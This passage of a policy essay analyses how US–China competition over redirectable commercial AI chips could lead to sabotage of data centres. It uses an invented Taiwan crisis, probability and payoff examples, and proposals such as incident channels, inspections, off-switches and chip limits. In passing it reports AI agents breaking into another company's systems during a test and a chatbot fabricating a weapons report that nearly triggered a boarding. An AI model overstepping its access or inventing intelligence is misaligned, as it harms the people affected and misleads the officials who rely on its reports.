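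Delaney thinks the United States could also dismiss a serious Chinese threat as another bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He expects China to begin with cyberattacks, though, which would leave time to negotiate.

A war over Taiwan could change these estimates. Delaney remarks that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun. Suppose this raised his second figure from 60 to 80 percent. The chance of effective Chinese action would then rise from 42 to 56 percent. But a country already at war might be less willing to back down. If his third figure fell from 60 to 40 percent, the chance that all three happen would fall slightly, to about 22 percent. A war over Taiwan could therefore make Chinese attacks on data centres more likely without making China more likely to stop the American project.

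### Misreading a rival before advanced AI arrives

In a volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, and those states assume the worst if they can't tell defence from offence. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, while each was deeply unsure of the other.

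Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma harder, partly because private companies make many of the important decisions, for reasons that may be unrelated to their government's policy. She warns that a company's misstep could start an escalation that no government intended. This risk is especially high with latent compute, because companies move chips around all the time.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave time for many crises in this zone, where each side has to guess. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to do almost any valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the zone will be shorter and may include fewer crises, but governments will have less time to learn to read each other.

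Kreps hopes that AGI will eventually help by simulating how each side might react to a blockade or sanctions. Such simulations could be useful, but not in a crisis that happens before AGI exists. Today's systems are less reliable and may add to the confusion.

A recent incident may already have shown how AI could affect a crisis between the United States and China. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship, until a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The details are uncertain, because Huxiu gives conflicting dates for the incident and the Pentagon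 declined to comment to CNN. If the account is broadly right, the senior analyst prevented a confrontation because there was still time to check the report.

War games offer some evidence about how people might behave when they think they are losing the AI race. In one, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players represent governments and technology companies. Its developers found that governments which saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and that interruptions to the chip supply were destabilizing and slowed AI progress without stopping it. Players don't have to live with the consequences of a war, so they may be more willing to start one than real leaders. Still, a Taiwan crisis would combine the two conditions that caused trouble in the game, a government that sees itself falling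 behind and an interrupted supply of chips.

### A hypothetical crisis over Taiwan

The following crisis and its probabilities are invented. It takes place while both countries are pursuing superintelligence but before either has started a dash.

On day 1, China announces that its coast guard will inspect every ship bound for Taiwan. Shipping companies stay away, and exports of AI chips almost stop.

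On day 3, American cloud companies realise that they may receive no new chips for months. They raise prices and limit what free users can do. A leading AI developer, after negotiating since the spring, completes a deal to rent 400,000 H100-equivalents from a social media company. The company had been using them to choose posts and adverts. The US government, worried about sabotage, sends guards to the largest data centres.

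On day 5, Chinese intelligence officers see that services are shrinking, a large block of chips has moved to a frontier developer, and soldiers are standing outside the buildings. Before the crisis, they gave a 5 percent chance that Washington would begin a dash in a confrontation like this one. They judge that such signs would appear 90 percent of the time if a dash had begun and 30 percent of the time if it had not, so they raise their estimate to about 14 percent.

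On day 6, Beijing asks Washington what is happening and gets no reply, because American officials are arguing about who should answer. The Chinese officers think there is an 80 percent chance that a government with something to hide would stay silent, compared with 50 percent for a government with nothing to hide. Their estimate of the probability that Washington is hiding something therefore rises to 20 percent.

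Beijing's best choice now depends on how well it expects sabotage to work. Its threshold for acting is 35 percent if sabotage would achieve little, so it waits, but only 17 percent if sabotage would work well, so it acts. In this version, Chinese hackers assure their leaders that they can disable the cooling systems at two large American sites, but say that new guards and emergency security checks will soon lock them out. Beijing approves the operation and orders Chinese companies to pool their idle chips in case it needs a counter-dash.

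On day 9, the cooling fails. American investigators soon suspect China, and satellites show new activity at Chinese data centres. Washington can't replace the chips it has lost and believes that Beijing has moved, so it orders every large cloud company to hand over capacity for research. This starts the dash that Beijing had wrongly thought was already under way.

On day 5, the Chinese officers wrongly treated the signs as three times as likely with a dash as without one. A blockade would cause most of these signs by itself. Companies that expect a chip shortage will ration their services and rent any capacity they can find, and a government that fears sabotage will post guards. If the signs would appear 80 percent of the time without a dash, the officers should have raised their estimate from 5 percent to only 5.6 percent. Even after the silence on day 6, it would have been about 9 percent,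 well below either threshold.

Beijing could also have waited. A dash that began on day 3 would have been far from finished on day 20, when the evidence would have been better. Beijing hurried because its hackers warned that they would soon lose their access. The guards would have made the sites safer in the long run, but for a few days they gave China a reason to strike while it still could.

A real crisis might well stop earlier. Chinese leaders might refuse to attack a nuclear power's territory on a 20 percent suspicion, or American leaders might see that a dash would not bring back the lost chips or end the blockade. But the crisis could get this far without either government wanting a war, or even superintelligence.

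### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. That term could cause confusion, since a channel for "super intelligence incidents" also covers ordinary AI.

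In late September, Huxiu described the channel as only a concept and said the two sides had not settled who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security. According to the article, China wanted equal treatment and did not want one side to control the definition. In the Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cites people close to China's negotiators, 玉渊谭天 expected the November talks to cover what counts as a major risk, which events the governments should report, and how quickly.

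In November Bessent said the United States and China were "establishing" a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next dialogue would take place on the 27th.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, who spoke afterwards, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained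 how the agreement would work. Even a well-designed agreement of this kind would not have prevented the hypothetical crisis above, in which people made every decision.

The two armed forces have more practice talking to each other. Global Times reports that their working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in early November, and that naval officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai during the week of the summit. In a confrontation over Taiwan, officers could use these contacts to stop a collision between ships from becoming a battle, but the contacts are less suited to explaining why a company in Tennessee has rented more chips.

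The planned AI channel may not cover that either. Discussions have focused on events such as a model escaping control, and a commercial lease is not obviously an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, says much depends on whether the two governments define the word and on who answers at each end.

An answer on day 6 of the invented crisis would have helped only a little. If Beijing put the chance of a dash at 20 percent and Washington then called to deny one, Beijing would have to consider whether a government that had begun a dash would also deny it. If such a government would call half the time and an innocent one always would, Beijing's estimate would fall to 11 percent. If both would always call, the estimate would stay at 20 percent. A government that had secretly begun a dash would have good reason to call, so a denial without evidence should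 not reassure anyone much.

The channel looks more useful for accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face, during a test. If agents like these damaged a Chinese data centre during a Taiwan crisis, Beijing would probably assume that Washington had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The agents' owner could at least help shut them down and hand over records of what they did, which Chinese engineers could check against the damage.

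## Which measures would make latent compute more stabilizing?

Latent compute would be more stabilizing if states could redirect it only slowly and visibly. A rival that expected months of warning would have less reason to sabotage chips that are still serving customers. Other measures would protect the chips or give rivals less reason to attack them. Analysts disagree most about protection, because defences that discourage a premature attack also protect chips that a state really is redirecting.

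### Should data centres be easy or hard to attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres to stay vulnerable. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Cities on both sides stayed exposed, so neither government could hope to start a nuclear war and escape retaliation. In the same way, a government with exposed data centres can't count on finishing a dash, and its rival has less reason to fear one. They also want the sites to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

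Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War too, but their AGI Rideout strategy would make American AI infrastructure resilient. They reason that a country able to ride out an attack does not need to strike first, and its rival gains little by attacking. They present this as a way for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options as it can, rather than as a way to win the race or slow it down.

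Each camp is right about part of the Cold War. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed, but both sides protected their missiles in hardened silos and submarines. A data centre is like a city because its owner would suffer badly from losing it, and like a missile because its owner may need it to respond to a rival's dash.

We can compare what each course would achieve by checking when sabotage would benefit a rival. A rival attacks if s × q × v is greater than k, where s is the chance of a dash, q is the chance that sabotage would stop it, v is the loss avoided by stopping it, and k is the loss from attacking. Suppose v is 100, k is 20, and the rival puts s at 0.3 while the chips serve customers and at 0.95 once it has good evidence of a dash.

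| Data centres | q | Value of attacking chips that serve customers | Value of attacking an apparent dash | What the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left vulnerable | 0.7 | 21 | 66.5 | Both |
| Partly protected | 0.4 | 12 | 38 | Only the dash |
| Heavily protected | 0.2 | 6 | 19 | Neither |

Vulnerability makes the threat against a dash credible, but it also makes an early attack worthwhile. Heavy protection prevents the early attack but also removes the threat. Partial protection looks best here, but it would fail to deter an early attack in a crisis that raised s to 0.6, because attacking chips in ordinary use would then be worth 24. A government also can't set q precisely, because q depends on what the attacker has prepared.

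Barnett and Scher describe a similar balance in the security of AI projects. Threats of sabotage work only if security is strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. It is doubtful that any level of security does both, because a group that steals a state's hacking tools can exploit the same weaknesses.

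Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that very good security could leave a rival with missiles as its only way to stop an AI project. A well-funded project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own software bugs, and better surveillance could catch human saboteurs. The rival might then fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed a secret project was inside, and so risk nuclear war. Even imperfect protection would create this problem if it kept one worried rival from getting in, or from doing enough damage once inside.

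Some data centers may soon become more secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design meant to protect AI models from the most capable states. It uses strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND says builders could use the design today with proven technology, but recommends it for national security and emergency response, so most commercial sites would presumably remain easier to attack.

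Suppose a rival loses 5 by trying covert sabotage, which stops a dash 20 percent of the time, and 40 by launching a missile attack, which works half the time. With s at 0.3, covert sabotage has an expected benefit of 6, more than the loss of 5, so the rival tries it. A missile attack has an expected benefit of 15, less than the loss of 40, so if hardening rules out covert sabotage, the rival does not attack the chips. But if it later becomes 95 percent sure of a dash, the expected benefit of a missile attack rises to 47.5, and the rival has no milder step to try first. Hardening would make attacks rarer, but those that still happened would be much more dangerous.

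For chips in ordinary commercial use, resilience still seems better than deliberate vulnerability, which would expose them to criminals and third countries as well as to the rival it was meant to reassure. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that the American AI sector is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure anyone would be physically and politically difficult.

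### Protection and retaliation

Mueller's chapter sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI into three strategies. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to succeed, "threaten and respond" makes it more harmful to the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive.

Protection includes concealment, hardening, active defences and spare capacity, but an attacker can pick whatever the owner has left unprotected. Missile defences around a data centre achieve little if a saboteur can cut off its electricity at an unguarded substation. Protection also fails to deter an attacker who would lose almost nothing by trying, because even a very small chance of success then justifies an attack. The "preempt" part of the strategy involves destroying the rival's means of attack first, which Mueller warns could start a major war.

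Retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race. Mueller compares such a country to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take a queen. If a Chinese attack destroyed five million American chips and the American response destroyed one million Chinese ones, Beijing might consider that a good exchange. Washington would have to threaten something other than data centres, and Beijing might doubt that Washington would follow through. Placing likely targets near civilians could make such a threat more believable, because an attack would be more likely to bring retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend the opposite.

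Mueller thinks resilience and the ability to identify attackers are especially attractive because they pose little threat to anyone. Making latent compute resilient can be more threatening. A reserve set of data centres would protect against the loss of the first, but a rival would count the chips in both as available for a dash. Spare transformers, cooling equipment and network connections would be less alarming, because they help a country recover without adding to its compute.

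### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives one author's opinion rather than the institute's, lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. Applied to a dash, they are:

- A state can't complete a dash without crossing the red line.
- Rivals can tell when a state has crossed it.
- Rivals can explain clearly where it is.
- Rivals are believably able to carry out their threat.
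- They are also believably willing to.
- The threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain.
- The state's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

MIRI's main objection to MAIM concerns the first three. Like Wildeford and Delaney, the author thinks a state could advance in steps too small to justify a response, and adds that a red line at fully automated AI research comes very late. MAIM's proponents hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but this argument is circular if nobody can monitor the red line without inspections.

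The author also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises the author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Such exercises are weak evidence, but in Choussat's model of physical attacks, a determined victim could also recover from most late attacks.

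MIRI suggests moving the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than the work the chips do, and a country can't make a dash for advanced AI without them. But an earlier red line would delay some of the benefits of AI as well as the dangers.

A bigger difficulty for latent compute is that both countries have already crossed such a line. A ceiling at present stocks would lock in an American lead of about seven to one, which China would be unlikely to accept. An equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up most of its chips. If either government enforced a ceiling through sabotage, it would be attacking ordinary commercial data centres, and a stabilizing measure should prevent such attacks.

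### Slowing the switch

States could instead limit how many chips any one job can use. If the limit were 100,000 H100-equivalents, a training run of 10^28 operations that takes 58 days on five million chips would take about eight years. But the limit would not slow a thousand experiments of 10^25 operations each, because each needs only 10,000 chips for a month. Five million chips could still finish them all in 58 days.

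A limit of 1,000 chips would stretch each of those experiments to about 290 days. It would also end almost all frontier training, but companies could still serve customers because each copy of a model usually runs on far fewer chips. States would probably have to lower any limit over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training across scattered sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

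The other option is to make redirecting chips take longer. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one for customers does. An agreement could limit data centres that serve customers to slow connections, so an operator would have to install new network equipment before a large training run.

How much this helps depends on whether the rival can see the installation. In this example, the rival needs 20 days to notice whatever is visible, and both sides take equally long to redirect their chips and then need 60 days to complete a dash. Day 0 is when the dasher begins redirecting its chips.

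| Time to redirect | Can the rival see it? | Dasher finishes | Rival finishes | Dasher's lead | Rival's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Yes | Day 75 | Day 95 | 20 days | 55 days |
| 15 days | No | Day 75 | Day 110 | 35 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | Yes | Day 150 | Day 170 | 20 days | 130 days |
| 90 days | No | Day 150 | Day 260 | 110 days | 40 days |

If the rival can see the work, slower redirection gives it 130 days of warning instead of 55 and leaves the lead unchanged. But if the rival can't see it, slower redirection triples the lead, because the rival needs 90 days to redirect its own chips after it notices. Slow connections could therefore be destabilizing unless inspectors can check them.

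More warning also gives the rival more time to attack chips while they are out of service. That should discourage a dash, but it would make false alarms more dangerous, since routine network upgrades would look like the start of a dash. Slow connections would also do little to stop AIs from doing research on the chips that now serve customers, because that work may not need new cables.

### What remains during a pause

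An agreed pause would stop some of the work that chips do, but the chips would stay installed. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual worldwide halt on frontier AI, which might need to last decades while researchers learn how to make the technology safe. Their open questions include which chips governments would need to monitor during the halt and how to ensure that nobody uses monitored chips to violate it.

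If each country's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year through a two-year pause, it would be nearly seven times as large at the end, and the 58-day training run would take about nine days. A pause that lets countries keep adding chips therefore makes a dash faster once the pause ends or somebody cheats. A ban on new chips would prevent this, but AI services could then grow only through greater efficiency, and the existing chips would wear out.

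Two American companies paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, which covered training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

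These cases show that a developer can stop a training run and start it again within weeks, while keeping the chips it needs. They are weak evidence of how a state would behave. OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to their own safety problems, and neither pause depended on a rival believing it or doing the same. A government would have to worry that its rival was using the time to get ahead. It would also know that the other government could order its companies to resume, so a voluntary pause by an American company should not reassure Beijing for long.

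### Inspections and off-switches

Inspections could help most when both governments are nervous. In the hypothetical Taiwan crisis, Chinese officers put the chance of an American dash at 14 percent after seeing several ambiguous signs. Suppose inspectors detect a dash 80 percent of the time when there is one and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there isn't. A clean report would lower the officers' estimate to about 3 percent, while an alarm would raise it to about 72 percent.

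False alarms would become common if inspectors judged each site separately. With 50 sites and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one is 92 percent. The governments would need to agree in advance on how to recheck an alarm and how long to wait before acting on it.

Inspectors would also see secrets that neither side wants to reveal, which is the main reason governments resist them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes speeding up the development of verification technology that could support agreements between parties that distrust each other. Its recommendations should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. Verification research seems to fit, because governments can fund it now and decide later whether to let anyone use the results.

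Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions they would need to halt frontier AI on demand. They rate the risk of war as low if governments build the Off Switch and then halt frontier AI, and high if governments rely on threats of sabotage. These ratings are their own judgements, and they accept that building the switch and achieving a halt would be difficult.

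The risks of a joint off-switch depend on who can use it. If either government could shut down both countries' chips, each would have an almost perfect means of sabotage. A government that feared such a shutdown might disconnect its chips from the switch, and its rival could easily mistake this for the start of a dash. If both governments had to agree to a shutdown, a state that had begun a dash could refuse. The safest design may be to give each country control of its own switch and let the other verify that it has been used, but that only helps if both want to stop.

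An off-switch could also make a dash easier. To stop all large clusters quickly, a government needs a list of them, legal authority over their owners and a tested way to give orders. It would need the same things to redirect the clusters to a national project. A law could let officials stop work but not assign new work, though a rival might not expect that restriction to survive an emergency.

### A cartel of states and companies

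Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think attempts to control AI as a whole will fail. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members could require digital watermarks, special hardware or isolated networks for AI in weapons, and check each other's compliance. They would refuse to supply advanced military AI to countries that did not follow the rules.

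Their precedent is the long-range rocket. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept using liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because those could carry heavier payloads. Outsiders could then tell the two apart, though nobody had made these choices for that purpose.

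Companies might join a cartel for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and can insist on certified products, and a company outside the cartel could lose access to markets. Vaynman and Volpe cite American chemical companies, which supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year from exclusion.

The proposal would do more for weapons than for latent compute, because a watermark on a missile's software does not show whether a commercial cluster has begun automated AI research. A cartel could adapt the idea by requiring distinctive hardware at sites that only serve customers, so that inspectors could recognise a site built for training. But Vaynman and Volpe say that a cartel is possible only if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals, and if secret advantages would be small and brief. Leaders who believed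 this would have little reason to dash for AGI.

### Giving rivals less reason to act

The United States could write Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack a rival's AI progress into its official doctrine. It could also show that it does not intend to dominate other countries by being open about its military posture and restrained in using new AI-based capabilities. Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises to be enough, but sees them as a basis for further steps.

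The promise would require little sacrifice, but it could encourage a government that had held back for fear of sabotage to dash. Mazarr argues that the United States should therefore keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, which in practice would preserve its ability to counter-dash. He also wants countries to hide and disperse parts of their AI infrastructure while being transparent and learning as much as possible about each other. These aims are in tension, because if both sides hide their data centres well, neither can easily confirm that the other is keeping its promise.

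Rewards could make peace more valuable. Mueller says rewards work best when the benefits continue only as long as a country behaves well, and when neither side gains much by cheating. The United States might, for example, let Chinese companies take part in some joint AI development as long as China did not sabotage American data centres. In the game of waiting and moving, if this raised the payoff of mutual waiting from 10 to 13, waiting would be the better choice as long as the chance that the rival moves was below 29 percent, rather than 17 percent. But the shared technology could also make China better at sabotage or at a dash.

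Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. A government could easily do this, but AI companies have more influence over what people expect, and they attract investment by promising dramatic results.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress enforcement because verification only reveals that a state has broken an agreement, while enforcement makes breaking it less attractive. In one of their payoff tables, a state gets a payoff of 3 whether it races alone or both sides hold back, so even a small penalty for racing alone would favour restraint. If racing alone were worth 10, the penalty would have to exceed 7. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point and admit that few concrete proposals exist. Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, so they could punish a dash only if it were slow and other countries noticed it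 early.
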